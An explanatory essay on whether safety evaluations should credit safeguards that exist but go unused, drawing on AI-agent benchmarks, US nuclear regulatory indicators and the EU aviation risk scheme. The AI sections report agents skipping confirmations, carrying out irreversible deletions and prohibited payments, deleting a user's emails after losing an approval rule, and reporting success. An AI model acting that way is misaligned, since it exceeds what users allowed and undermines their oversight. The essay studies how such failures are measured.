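# Should AI safety evaluations credit safeguards that exist but are not used?

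## What it means for a safeguard to go unused

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm, such as a content filter, a monitor that watches an AI system's actions, an approval step before a payment, a backup pump in a power station or an operator's trained response to an alarm. A safety evaluation credits a safeguard by lowering the estimated risk or raising a score because the safeguard exists. This credit is easy to justify when the safeguard acts and the harm stops. But most safeguards are idle most of the time, and the evaluator must then decide how much credit to give a measure that was ready, or appeared to be, but was not used.

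The problem often comes up with AI agents, language models that work through a task in steps by running commands, querying databases and calling other software. Suppose a user asks an agent to count the "quick pit stops" in a racing database, and neither the request nor the database defines "quick". The agent could ask a person by calling a tool, ask_human(), but it picks its own cut-off instead. The cut-off happens to match what the user meant, so the count is right. What should the evaluation record about the unused tool?

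The undefined pit stop comes from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, in which Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 programming and database tasks around gaps of this sort and measured whether agents asked about them. They criticize ordinary benchmarks for rewarding only the finished answer, so that an agent that guesses luckily "will score identically" to one that asked. To limit lucky guesses in their own tasks, reviewers removed any gap that an agent could fill by search or guesswork, and kept a task only if reference models without the tool passed it at most 5% of the time. An agent that doesn't ask about a gap in HiL-Bench has therefore almost always missed a question it needed to ask. Outside a purpose-built test, nobody has that assurance, and a log that shows no calls to the tool and no harm could have several quite different explanations.

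### Four situations that look the same

A demand is a situation that needs the safeguard to prevent harm. The simplest reason for a safeguard to go unused is that no demand arose. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe an airline customer-service agent, running on the by now elderly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that cancelled two duplicate bookings and did not look the reservations up again to confirm. Both cancellations had gone through, so the check would have found nothing wrong, and the benchmark gave the run a perfect 1.0. AgentPex, the auditing tool that the three built, flagged the omission all the same. Their reason is that software calls can fail silently, in which case the same habit leaves a customer believing in a cancellation that never happened. (The re-check came from AgentPex's own predicted plan for the task, so one can argue about whether it was ever a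 required step.)

A safeguard may also go unused because another safeguard met the need for it. If an agent tries to delete a protected file and the permission system refuses, the file is safe even though the agent's own caution did nothing. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only violations that an agent carried out, not those that it only proposed or that were blocked. This is a sensible way to count damage, but as a measure of the agent it gives the same mark to a model that never tried anything improper and a model that a filter stopped every time. In *EpiSEM-Bench*, by contrast, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let the tools in their test environment carry out prohibited operations, so no second safeguard makes up for an agent's bad decision.

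People usually worry about the case in which a situation calls for a safeguard and nobody uses it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) includes a run in which the instructions to Gemini 3 Flash escalated from archiving a limited set of items to a sweeping, irreversible deletion. The model could have asked the user to confirm, but it deleted everything and reported success. When the user did want the deletion, a run like this ends well, and the outcome doesn't reveal that the model skipped the confirmation.

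Finally, the safeguard may have looked available when it would not have worked. A user of the agent OpenClaw, who directs safety work at Meta's superintelligence lab, had told it to wait for her approval before acting. By her account, relayed in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the agent lost that instruction when it summarised its own conversation history, and then deleted her emails. A list of her mailbox's safeguards made an hour earlier would have included the approval rule. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) uses the term "failed stops" for related cases, in which a user intervened but the running process continued. Such defects can go unnoticed until the safeguard is needed. Checking helps only for a while. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want independent auditors to verify that the safeguards AI companies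 promise exist, but they warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

### Why a merged count cannot be read

An indicator that counts all four situations as "not used" has no stable meaning. Suppose an agent uses its ask-a-human tool in 20 of 1,000 runs. If those were the only runs in which it needed to ask, it asked every time it should have. If it needed to ask in 200 runs, including those 20, it failed to ask in nine out of ten. The tool goes unused in 980 runs either way, so that count doesn't show whether the agent did well or badly unless evaluators also count the runs in which it needed to ask.

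Counting harms does not fix the indicator, because the number of harms depends on how often the safeguard is needed as well as on how well it performs. A deployment can have no recorded harms because its safeguards are good or because its users rarely make risky requests, and the record does not distinguish between these cases until the users change.

Zhang and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure the ambiguity. In one pair of tasks, a user asks an agent to pay a supplier $42,800. Approval is on file and the recipient's account checks out, but the record the agent reads omits the approver's payment limit. The limit is $30,000 in one version, which prohibits the payment, and $50,000 in the other, which allows it. The agent's ordinary tools show the same information in both versions, but a separate audit tool provides the missing limit on request. An agent that pays without requesting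 it breaks the rule in the first version and does no harm in the second, even though it acts the same way in both.

Results across the 300 pairs show that an outcome score can mislead by making the less careful agent look better. When the audit tool was available and the operation was permitted, the small model Qwen3-14B completed 94.7% of tasks and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed 68.1%. But Qwen recovered the missing facts and then completed the task in only 15.4% of cases, compared with 66.3% for DeepSeek. In the prohibited twins, Qwen carried out the forbidden operation under at least one tested omission in 94.0% of tasks, compared with 9.3% for DeepSeek.

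The payment example also shows a weakness in the definition of a demand. In hindsight, the $50,000 world contained no demand, but given what the agent knew, both worlds called for the check. Similarly, the guess about the pit stops was right, so in hindsight the human had nothing to correct, but the agent had no way of knowing that. Hindsight is the right standard for counting harms but a poor one for judging a safeguard that depends on someone's choice. An agent that can't tell the two worlds apart can't be skipping the check only in the harmless one, so its conduct when nothing was at stake is evidence about its conduct when something is.

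### Availability, activation, invocation

Three more terms distinguish these cases. Availability means that a safeguard is in place and could do its job if triggered now. Activation means that the safeguard acts in a given event, whatever triggered it. Invocation is activation that a person or a model decides on. A smoke detector wired to a sprinkler can activate without being invoked, but the ask_human() tool activates only when invoked.

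Engineers use the term "probability of failure on demand" for the share of demands on which a safeguard does not prevent the harm it is there to prevent, but official definitions of the term emphasize availability. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines it as the system's "safety unavailability" when a demand occurs. *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, similarly describes it as the probability that an item "is not able to perform" its safety function if a demand occurs, averaged over the interval between two tests. An ISO definition in the IADC Lexicon's *Probability of Failure on Demand PFD* entry explicitly includes both failures that happened before the demand and failures caused by the demand itself.

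The difference is often small for a pump, which generally runs on demand if it is able to, but it is large for software. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a critical reading of the standard, gives the example of a program that restarts between widely spaced demands. The program is never down when a demand comes, so its unavailability is zero, but it may still respond wrongly to certain inputs every time it receives them. The chapter's conclusion is that "Unavailability is not the same as available-but-unsuccessful". An agent's help tool is a more extreme case. It can be available all year, with almost zero unavailability, and still fail on most demands because the agent does not call it. Only the broad reading, which counts every demand that ends in the harm, includes these failures.

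### The chain from demand to prevented harm

For a safeguard to succeed on a demand, four things have to happen. It must be present and in working order. Something, whether a sensor, a person or a model, must recognise the need. That recognition must lead to a trigger. And the safeguard, once triggered, must be effective against the harm at hand: a question to a human does no good if the answer arrives after the payment has left. For any given demand, the probability of success is the product

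P(success) = P(present) × P(recognised, if present) × P(triggered, if present and recognised) × P(effective, if all of these hold).

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so the formula does not assume that the links are independent. However, evaluators need to measure each link under the right conditions, because multiplying a recognition rate from easy cases by an effectiveness rate from hard cases gives a number that describes neither set of cases.

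The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. One column is for a safeguard that a model has to choose to use. The other is for a fixed safety path, a permanently installed chain from sensor to decision logic to protective action that runs automatically.

| Link | Model must choose it | Fixed safety path |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Need recognised | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Triggered | 0.80 | 1.00 |
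| Effective | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Success on demand | about 0.53 | about 0.93 |

Both safeguards are available 99% of the time, so an inspector who checked only availability would rate them equal. Over 1,000 demands, however, the fixed path would let through about 69 harms and the chosen safeguard about 473. Raising the chosen safeguard's availability from 0.99 to 1 would improve its success rate by only half a percentage point, while raising recognition from 0.70 to 0.90 would improve it by 15 points. For safety functions that act only occasionally, the lowest integrity level in IEC 61508 requires failure on fewer than one demand in ten. The fixed path would meet that requirement, but the chosen safeguard would miss it by a wide margin.

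An AI agent can recognize a problem without triggering the safeguard meant for it. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one DeepSeek model spelled out the danger in its reasoning in 81 to 87% of the runs in which it went on to confirm a harmful booking. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents had gathered enough evidence to see that they needed outside help in 98.6% of the runs that called for it, yet 33.5% of those runs continued until the budget ran out. The agents may not have drawn the conclusion the evidence supported, so this second result only bounds how often they recognized the need for help. When a model has already noticed the problem, improving the warning does little to repair the safeguard.

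The chain also helps distinguish the situations described earlier. The first or last link was broken if a safeguard only seemed available, and one of the two middle links was broken if nobody invoked it. If no demand arose, the chain never started, so the event by itself doesn't test any link. If another safeguard acted first, the event may have tested some of the links, but to find out which, an evaluator has to look at what the agent attempted.

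The formula does not account for safeguards that activate without a demand. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, call omission a critical failure mode of any protection mechanism, but note that a shutdown in the wrong situation can also be dangerous. An agent that refuses everything would score very well on demands and be useless. *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, therefore classes an unnecessary refusal as incapability rather than safe behaviour.

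### Three answers

Evaluators have settled on three ways to value an unused safeguard, which appear more in rules and scoring practices than in any named debate. The first credits availability, so a safeguard lowers the estimated risk if it was in place and working, as in a reactor indicator that counts standby cooling whether or not the operators needed it. The second credits a safeguard only for events in which it acted. The third credits tested response to a demand, based on the share of demands, real or staged, on which the safeguard demonstrably prevented the harm.

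## The case for crediting availability: how nuclear regulators count unused cooling

American nuclear regulation has one of the clearest rules for crediting a safeguard that nobody used. The rule concerns removing heat from a reactor after it shuts down. A scram, or rapid shutdown, stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the fragments of split atoms keep decaying, and in a large plant they still release tens of megawatts of heat hours later. If nothing carries that heat away, the cooling water boils off and the fuel eventually melts.

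After a scram, operators usually remove the decay heat with the same equipment that cools the reactor while it makes electricity. The main feedwater pumps send water to the steam generators or, in a boiling water reactor, straight into the reactor vessel, where the heat turns it to steam. The steam passes through the main steam isolation valves, goes around the stopped turbine through bypass valves and reaches the main condenser, where it turns back into water and is pumped round again. A pressurized water reactor can instead feed its steam generators from a smaller auxiliary feedwater system and vent the steam to the atmosphere, and a boiling water reactor can release steam through relief valves into a large pool of water. If the normal path sits idle after a scram, it may have failed, or the crew may have chosen another route.

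### What the indicator counted

Since 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has graded power reactors partly on numbers that their owners report every quarter. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry association, set out the rules for these numbers in its *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2001), which it developed with NRC staff. One indicator, "unplanned scrams with loss of normal heat removal", was the number of times in the previous 12 quarters that a plant had an unplanned scram (a rapid reactor shutdown), manual or automatic, and lost its normal path for removing heat before the reactor reached the conditions for its long-term cooling systems. The loss could cause the scram or happen during the recovery from it.

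A plant had lost the path if all main feedwater flow stopped, the condenser no longer had enough vacuum to remove the decay heat, every main steam line had a fully closed isolation valve, or too little bypass capacity remained to hold the reactor's temperature and pressure. Even then, the scram counted only if the operators could not easily recover the path from the control room without diagnosis or repair. Under a clarifying note on equipment that the crew left idle, the test is whether the path is "available, not whether the operators choose to use that path or some other ...".

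The guideline works this out in examples:

| What happened around an unplanned scram | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Operators closed all main steam isolation valves to control the cooldown and could readily reopen them from the control room | No |
| Operators closed the same valves to isolate a steam leak | Yes |
| All operating feedwater pumps tripped after the scram because of low suction pressure | Yes |
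| Operators scrammed the reactor by hand because feedwater was failing, before the automatic system reacted | Yes |
| A pressurized water reactor vented steam to the atmosphere for a sustained period | Yes |
| The condenser lost some vacuum but could still remove the decay heat | No |
| The plant lost all main feedwater because the outside power supply failed | No |

The valves are closed in both of the first two cases. A crew that is only controlling the cooldown can reopen them, but reopening them with a leaking steam line would restart the leak, so in that case the path is effectively unavailable.

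Some of the other examples fit the rule less neatly, so the count was never a pure measure of the cooling that remained. The guideline gives sustained venting as an example of lost bypass capacity, so using another path can be evidence that the normal one had failed. The guideline also excludes failures of the outside power supply, even though they take main feedwater away. This is probably because the NRC wanted to grade the plant and not the grid, and because a separate indicator covered the emergency generators that take over in a blackout.

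A plant with up to two such scrams in three years stayed in the green band, in which the NRC adds no oversight. More than two put it in the white band, more than 10 in yellow and more than 20 in red. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024), the agency generally drew the line between green and white so that about 95% of plants were green. Where it could, it drew the upper two lines where risk models showed the expected frequency of core damage rising by 1 in 100,000 and by 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. For this indicator, it first drew the line between green and white at four scrams, then lowered it to two in March 2000 after reviewing the plants' past records.

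### Why a choice between safe paths should not cost points

Suppose two nuclear plants scram and both cool down with auxiliary feedwater. At the first, main feedwater is available but the crew doesn't use it. At the second, the main feedwater pumps have broken down. Both logs show the same equipment doing the same job, and neither plant is damaged. But if the auxiliary pumps then fail, only the first crew can switch to main feedwater.

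Suppose, using invented numbers, that auxiliary feedwater fails once in 1,000 demands and attempts to restore main feedwater fail once in 20. The first plant then loses both once in 20,000 demands, if no single cause disables both, while the second loses its feedwater once in 1,000. A score based on what the crews used would rate the plants equal despite this twentyfold difference in risk, but the heat-removal indicator distinguishes them. Its stated purpose was to identify scrams that carry more risk than an uncomplicated one, and for that purpose the protection still in reserve matters more than which system the crew prefers.

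Counting the closure of isolation valves against a plant would also give its operators a reason unrelated to safety to leave the valves open, even when closing them is the right way to keep the reactor from cooling too fast. The NRC wanted indicators that "would encourage appropriate licensee and NRC actions" (a licensee is the company that holds the plant's operating license), and a penalty for choosing a different safe path would discourage such actions.

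This is a good argument, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. It covers operators who choose among several sufficient ways to cool the reactor, so another safeguard has always met the demand. It does not justify crediting a safeguard that was needed when neither it nor a substitute was used. Read literally, the indicator would have recorded no loss of heat removal if a crew had left a working feedwater system unused and let the core overheat. Nobody needed to worry about this, because training, written procedures and equipment that starts automatically make such neglect very unlikely, but the rule relies on these protections without measuring them.

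### When a recoverable safeguard still counts as available

Equipment that is out of position but that someone could put back is a harder case. For the heat-removal path, the 2001 guideline requires only the condition already given, that operators can easily recover it from the control room without diagnosis or repair. The guideline sets much stricter conditions for standby safety systems, which it divides into trains. A train is a set of components that together can do the system's job, typically a pump with its valves and piping. During a test, a train may be unable to start normally, and the owner would ordinarily have to report those hours as unavailable.

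The owner need not report them if a genuine starting signal would automatically override the test. Nor need the owner report them if a person could promptly restore the train, but here the Nuclear Energy Institute sets several conditions:

- The steps are in a written procedure, consist of a single action or a few simple ones, and require no diagnosis or repair.
- The person is in the control room, close to the controls, or stands at the right spot in the plant for the whole of the test, in contact with the control room.
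- Management has named this person in advance, and the restoration does not depend on anything else the control room may have to do at the time.

The aim is to credit only actions that are "virtually certain to be successful" under accident conditions, which the guideline defines as a probability of success nearly equal to 1.

These conditions secure recognition and triggering, the two middle links in the chain from demand to prevented harm. The ban on diagnosis removes most of the need for recognition, and the procedure and the waiting operator make triggering close to certain. When both links are very likely to succeed, the overall chance of success depends almost entirely on whether the equipment is in place and works, so availability is a fair stand-in for performance. An AI agent that has to notice for itself that it needs help doesn't meet these conditions.

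The guideline says that "under stressful chaotic conditions" several actions together may not be virtually certain to succeed, even if each is simple. Its examples include lifting test leads and landing wires (removing temporary test connections and reconnecting the permanent wiring) and clearing the tags that mark equipment as out of use. It also does not count as virtually certain some manual operation of systems built to run automatically, such as controlling the steam turbine that drives a high-pressure injection pump. An operator can start that pump with one action but must then keep adjusting it by hand to hold the flow steady, while the same crew may also be responding to a dozen alarms.

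Small chances of error also add up. Suppose a restoration has six steps, and a calm technician gets each one right 99% of the time. All six go right about 94% of the time. If stress lowers each step to 95%, that falls to about 74%. These figures are invented, and multiplying gives only a rough estimate because real mistakes under stress tend to occur together. Neither result is "nearly equal to 1", although a reviewer looking at any one step would probably call it easy.

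The guideline doesn't require a measured success rate. An owner earns the credit by showing that the action has the right features, and the inference from those features to near-certain success rests on engineering judgment. That judgment seems safe enough for one switch in a staffed control room, but it gets weaker as the action gets longer.

### Counting hours, then counting failures

The indicator to which these recovery rules belonged, safety system unavailability, applied the availability principle to equipment that waits for an accident. Owners calculated it for each train over 12 quarters:

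train unavailability = (planned hours + unplanned hours + fault exposure hours − reset hours) ÷ hours required

Planned hours are when the owner took the train out of service on purpose, mostly for maintenance and tests. Unplanned hours run from the discovery of a fault to its repair. Fault exposure hours are the time a train was broken before anyone knew, and reset hours are a correction that removes some old fault exposure hours. The system's score was the average over its trains. The rating for auxiliary feedwater turned white above 2%, yellow above 6% and red above 12%. If the plant needed a train for 24,000 hours in the three years, 2% was 480 hours, or 20 days.

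The rules for granting credit were fairly strict. Planned maintenance counted against the plant, even though it can prevent later breakdowns according to the guideline, because the train would be unavailable if an accident happened during the work. Owners could leave a major overhaul out of the count only if a quantitative risk assessment justified it. A train could be "operable" under the plant's license and still count as unavailable in the indicator. Owners also couldn't offset a weak system with a strong one elsewhere. For example, extra grid connections didn't improve the emergency generators' score, because the score was meant to show how the plant would cope after losing grid power.

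Hours out of service, however, are a poor guide to whether a pump will start when signaled. A pump can spend three years on standby with almost no time out of service and then fail to start. In 2001 the NRC was handling such failures one by one, through a separate risk evaluation, until it had an indicator for reliability. It got one in April 2006, when the agency and the industry replaced the train unavailability indicator with the Mitigating Systems Performance Index.

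The index is the sum of two terms. The NRC's *Mitigating System Performance Index* (2002), the draft guidance for the pilot program, defines both as changes in the estimated frequency of core damage relative to a baseline:

index = change due to unavailability + change due to unreliability

The unavailability term covers the hours when planned or unplanned maintenance or testing kept a train from doing its job while the reactor was running. The unreliability term covers the probability that the equipment would fail to start or keep running when needed, and it includes failures in tests as well as in real events. If a routine test reveals that a valve could not have opened, the plant's owner records one demand and one failure, "even if no actual demand existed".

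An invented example shows why the NRC adds the terms for time out of service and failures to start. Suppose that a plant with no working auxiliary feedwater would suffer one additional core damage event every 10,000 years. Each percentage point by which auxiliary feedwater becomes less dependable then adds one event in a million years, which is where the index turns white. If the share of hours out of service rises by half a point and the rate of failures to start rises by 0.7 of a point, neither change reaches the white threshold alone, but together they cross it. Adding the terms also credits good maintenance, because a pump that starts more dependably afterward can offset the additional hours out of service.

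The index is much closer than its predecessor to a probability of failure on demand, but it has some large gaps. Inspectors have to assess simultaneous failures of several components, common-cause failures (one cause that disables several safeguards), faults that routine tests can't reveal, and failures of passive parts. Component boundaries also limit what the index measures. For a valve that opens on an automatic safety signal, the pilot guidance included the relay that receives the signal but none of the circuitry that produces it. The index therefore measured how well equipment responded to a signal, but gave the NRC very little information about whether the signal would be sent.

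### The successor: could feedwater have been used?

In July 2007 the NRC replaced the heat-removal indicator with "unplanned scrams with complications". The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) sets it out as a flowchart of six questions, and a single "yes" makes the scram count. At a pressurized water reactor, a scram counts if two or more control rods failed to insert fully, the turbine failed to trip, an emergency power bus lost power, there was a safety injection signal, main feedwater was unavailable or unrecoverable, or the crew had to turn to a further emergency procedure. More than one complicated scram in four quarters puts the plant in the white band, and the indicator has no yellow or red band.

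Most of these questions concern what happened, and in the one about safety injection, activating a safeguard even counts as a bad sign. The feedwater question still follows the older principle. The test is whether main feedwater "could be used to feed the steam generators if necessary", so a crew that never needed it is not penalized for leaving it off. The operators must be able to get water flowing again within about 30 minutes, using procedures the plant had approved before the scram, without repair or improvisation.

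This wording is more precise about time than the 2001 phrase "easily recovered". It also allows more effort, since operators may manually control equipment that normally runs automatically, as long as a procedure covers it. The 30 minutes start when someone recognizes that the plant needs main feedwater. A crew could take an hour to recognize this and still have the full 30 minutes, so here too the credit does not depend on how quickly the crew recognizes the need.

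The 2013 guideline defines availability most loosely for plants whose design or procedures prevent the crew from restarting main feedwater after a scram. Their owners may still report that main feedwater was not lost, provided that the system is undamaged and available for use. This exception is fair to owners because it spares a plant from a penalty at every scram for the way it was built. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea of a reserve that the crew could use, because an undamaged pump in such a plant does not necessarily mean that protection remains.

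There is reasonably good evidence that the successor indicator finds dangerous events. Before adopting it, the NRC tested it on scrams that two of its programs had already identified as significant, one covering 2003 to mid-2004 and the other 2005 to mid-2006. The indicator flagged every scram for which the agency had enough information to apply the flowchart. It was also selective, since it would have put only about 5% of the industry in the white band when applied to data from 1995 to 2000. However, the comparison tested all six questions together, so it can't show how much the feedwater question contributed.

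### Why the disputes continued

The NRC gave mostly administrative reasons for the 2007 change. The heat-removal indicator had led to a long series of "frequently asked questions", the formal procedure by which a plant and the NRC settle how a rule applies to an event, and the NRC had already issued two notices about the indicator. The new indicator was also more current because it looked back one year instead of three. Riti (2026), in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, a paper for the Nuclear Energy Institute, adds that the old definition was ambiguous, that plants reported inconsistently, and that people worried about its effect on operators' decisions, including those about manual scrams. Neither the NRC nor Riti says the change was made because availability was the wrong thing to measure.

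Disputes continued under the successor indicator. The 2013 edition of the Nuclear Energy Institute's guideline lists rulings on individual scrams. A November 2008 scram at the Brunswick plant, where the ruling depended on whether feedwater was available, did not count as complicated. Neither did one at Robinson, but one at Wolf Creek did. A rewritten feedwater question took effect in October 2011. Riti reports that four of the eight questions plants have submitted to the NRC about indicators since 2022 concerned this one.

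Some of this trouble probably comes with the principle of crediting unused equipment. Regulators have to judge whether a crew could have used a pump that it didn't use, and the answer depends on the plant. Riti points to differences in design, such as feedwater pumps that run on steam at one plant and on electric motors at another. The paper also mentions the AP1000, a newer reactor with passive safety systems, which rely on natural forces such as gravity and need no pumps. Losing main feedwater matters less in such a plant, so a flowchart written for older reactors may flag a scram that carried little additional risk. According to NRC minutes from 2025, Southern Nuclear had presented a paper proposing adjustments for the AP1000.

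Riti's paper goes further and proposes abolishing the indicator. It argues mainly that the indicator is redundant, because another indicator already counts every unplanned scram, inspectors follow up each one, and the NRC evaluates the serious ones separately. It also objects that the threshold is based on what is unusual for the industry rather than on risk, which the NRC's own technical document confirms. Finally, it cites the ADVANCE Act and an executive order, which direct the agency to cut duplicate work and unnecessary burden.

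The redundancy argument is only partly convincing. A plain count of scrams gives the same score to a plant that had two clean shutdowns and a plant that had two shutdowns without usable feedwater, and both indicators existed to show that difference. Inspectors would still see it, but the published scores would no longer let anyone compare plants on it. Riti's paper also doesn't discuss the comparison in which the indicator flagged the significant scrams. On the other hand, a number that only confirms what inspectors already know, and that takes repeated rulings to calculate, may not be worth the effort. The paper comes from the industry that does much of that work, so its estimate of the benefit deserves some caution.

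The industry has also asked the NRC to end the Mitigating Systems Performance Index. In July 2025, according to NRC minutes, industry representatives questioned whether the index was still relevant, given past performance and the effort of maintaining it. The NRC's *ROP Task Force FAQ/Whitepaper Log* (2026), dated April 23, lists both proposals as "Under Review" and shows that the AP1000 paper is waiting on the outcome for the scram indicator. Benney (2026), in *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting*, writes that the agency "acknowledged receipt" of the two papers and has dropped a planned review of all its indicators to consider them case by case instead. The NRC (2026) put the papers' status on the agenda for its July meeting, but neither that meeting's notice nor the September notice, *Reactor Oversight Process Public Meeting* (NRC, 2026), records a decision.

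## Scoring a near miss by the safeguards that remained

The reactor indicators show whether a single idle cooling path was usable. European aviation authorities apply a similar principle to a series of safeguards. When two airliners come too close and nobody is hurt, an authority scores the event partly by how many safeguards remained that could have prevented a collision, including those that were not needed.

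The scheme is the European Risk Classification Scheme, which has applied since January 2021 under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020). It covers "occurrences", the safety events that people in civil aviation report to the authorities, and it must measure "the safety risk of an occurrence and not its actual outcome". Two events that hurt nobody can therefore get very different scores.

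### How the aviation score works

A score consists of a letter and a digit. The letter stands for the worst accident that the event was likely to become. An analyst picks one of ten accident types, such as airborne collision or fire, and estimates how many people could have died. The letters run from A, for no likelihood of an accident, through E, I, M and S to X, for an extreme catastrophe. A possible airborne collision gets an X if more than 100 people could have died. Under the European Commission's criteria, one large aircraft with more than 100 potential passengers is enough.

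The digit shows how far the event was from that accident. It comes from eight safeguards, which the scheme calls barriers, each with a fixed weight:

| Barrier | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design | Aircraft, equipment and infrastructure, including maintenance | 5 |
| 2. Tactical planning | Preparation before the flight or other activity | 2 |
| 3. Regulations, procedures, processes | Rules that are available, understandable and followed | 3 |
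| 4. Situational awareness and action | People who notice the hazard and act on it | 2 |
| 5. Warning systems | Alarms that work and that people obey | 3 |
| 6. Late recovery | Escape from a situation that is already close to an accident | 1 |
| 7. Protections | Whatever limits the outcome once the event has happened, including luck | 1 |
| 8. Low energy | The same as protections, but only for low-energy accidents such as ground damage | 1 |

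The analyst first identifies the barrier that stopped the event and labels it "stopped". Earlier barriers add nothing to the score, because they didn't prevent the accident. Each later barrier is "remaining known" if the analyst knows it still stood in the way, "remaining assumed" if the analyst only supposes so, "failed" (again known or assumed), or "not applicable". The analyst then adds up the weights of the stopped and remaining barriers and converts the sum to a digit. A sum of 0 gives 0, 1 or 2 gives 1, 3 or 4 gives 2, and so on up to 9. A higher digit means a safer event.

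Suppose a crew notices that another aircraft is on a converging course and turns away in time. More than 100 people could have died, so the letter is X. Crew awareness stopped the event and contributes 2. The analyst assumes that warning systems (3), late recovery (1) and protections (1) remained. The sum is 7, which gives the digit 4 and a score of X4, in the yellow band for elevated risk. The scheme also assigns each score a number, 100 for X4, so that authorities can add events together.

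If the analyst credited only the barrier that acted, the sum would be 2 and the score would be X1, which is red and has a value of 100,000. Crediting the three barriers that did not act therefore makes the event look a thousand times less risky.

That looks suspicious, but dropping the credit would create a worse problem. The next table shows how the same possible collision is scored depending on which barrier stopped it, assuming all later applicable barriers remained.

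| What stopped the event | Score with later barriers | Score for the stopping barrier alone |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | X5 (10) | X2 (10,000) |
| Crew awareness | X4 (100) | X1 (100,000) |
| Warning systems | X3 (1,000) | X2 (10,000) |
| Late recovery | X1 (100,000) | X1 (100,000) |
| Protections, including luck | X1 (100,000) | X1 (100,000) |

Crediting later barriers makes the score worse the later the rescue comes, as it should. Without that credit, a rescue by an alert crew scores no better than one by pure luck, and an event that got as far as the alarm looks safer than one the crew caught earlier. To judge how close an accident was, an authority has to consider what would have happened next.

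### What an assumption is worth

The method's weak point is that it counts an assumed barrier as much as a known one. If the analyst in the example has no information about the warning system, they could equally label it "failed assumed", because the definition of that label expressly allows for missing information. The sum would then fall from 7 to 4, and the score would change from X4 to X2, from yellow to red and from 100 to 10,000. The regulation doesn't specify how to choose between the two assumptions, so two careful analysts who agree on the facts of an event could give it scores that differ by a factor of 100.

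Assuming that a safeguard remained can leave out most of the risk, even when the assumption is probably right. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that the warning system remained. The probability-weighted average of the two values is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,090, about eleven times the 100 recorded in the statistics. The analyst would have to be about 99% sure to keep the average below twice the recorded value.

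The definition of the warning barrier makes such confidence hard to justify. Warning systems count if they are "fit for purpose, functioning, operational and are complied with". As written, this is stricter than the reactor indicators, because it includes the response to the alarm as well as the alarm. But in the example the alarm never sounded, so an analyst who writes "remaining" gives credit for a decision the crew never had to make. Maintenance records may show that the equipment worked, but they can't show that this crew, already busy with something that had gone wrong, would have obeyed the alarm.

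The scheme also credits luck, which the European Commission calls "providence". Luck has a weight of only 1, but in the example that point raises the sum from 6 to 7 and cuts the recorded risk tenfold. Removing another point, for late recovery, would not change the recorded risk, because sums of 5 and 6 give the same digit. This unevenness is a side effect of rounding, and it matters most when a single event decides whether an authority takes action.

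Adding weights also implies that the barriers fail independently. On average, two points of weight lower the value tenfold, so each additional barrier multiplies the risk by a fixed fraction, whatever else has gone wrong. But real barriers can share a cause of failure. If an aircraft's transponder (the device that answers radar and other aircraft's collision alarms) stops working, controllers may lose track of the aircraft at the same time as the alarms stop detecting it. An analyst who knows this can mark both barriers as failed, but one who relies on assumptions would probably credit both.

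The scheme is still useful for its purpose, which is to let authorities across Europe classify events in the same way and find the urgent ones. Its table of fixed weights is quick to apply, even to a report with few details. But its scores would be easier to trust if each came with a second score that left out the assumed barriers. A result such as "X4, or X1 on known barriers alone" would show readers that the more reassuring score relied on a guess about which barriers remained.

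### Giving idle equipment its chance of failure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives partial credit to safeguards that were available but not used. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor program in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* quotes the NRC's definition of a precursor as an event or condition that could lead to core damage if combined with further, postulated failures or errors. By the time of the NRC's current handbook for these analyses, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the program had analyzed more than 900 precursors, dating back to 1969.

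The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) defines two measures. If something disrupted the plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, the chance that such an event ends in core damage given everything that was broken or out of service at the time. If equipment was broken but nothing disrupted the plant, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. In general, a result of at least one in a million makes the event a precursor. A result of at least one in 1,000 makes it a "significant" precursor, which the agency reports to Congress.

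These calculations count failed equipment as failed and keep unused equipment at its estimated probability of failure. Later evidence can remove all credit for unused equipment. In one of the NRC's examples, a reactor shuts down and the normal systems cool it, so the crew doesn't need a standby injection system. Twenty days later the standby system fails a routine test, and engineers determine that it would not have worked during the shutdown either. The NRC treats the shutdown and the standby system's failure as overlapping events, although the failure didn't affect the shutdown. The European regulation doesn't require anyone to check afterwards whether an assumed barrier would have worked.

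On August 10, 2020, a storm with winds that peaked above 100 miles per hour damaged all six outside power sources at the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa, and the reactor shut down automatically. Both emergency diesel generators were already running because of an earlier grid disturbance, and they supplied the safety systems until outside power returned about 25 hours later. The core was not damaged, but the NRC's *Final ASP Analysis* (2021) put the conditional probability of core damage at 8 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 1,250. The program's annual report for 2020 counts one precursor with a probability above one in 10,000, which the NRC noted was the first since 2012.

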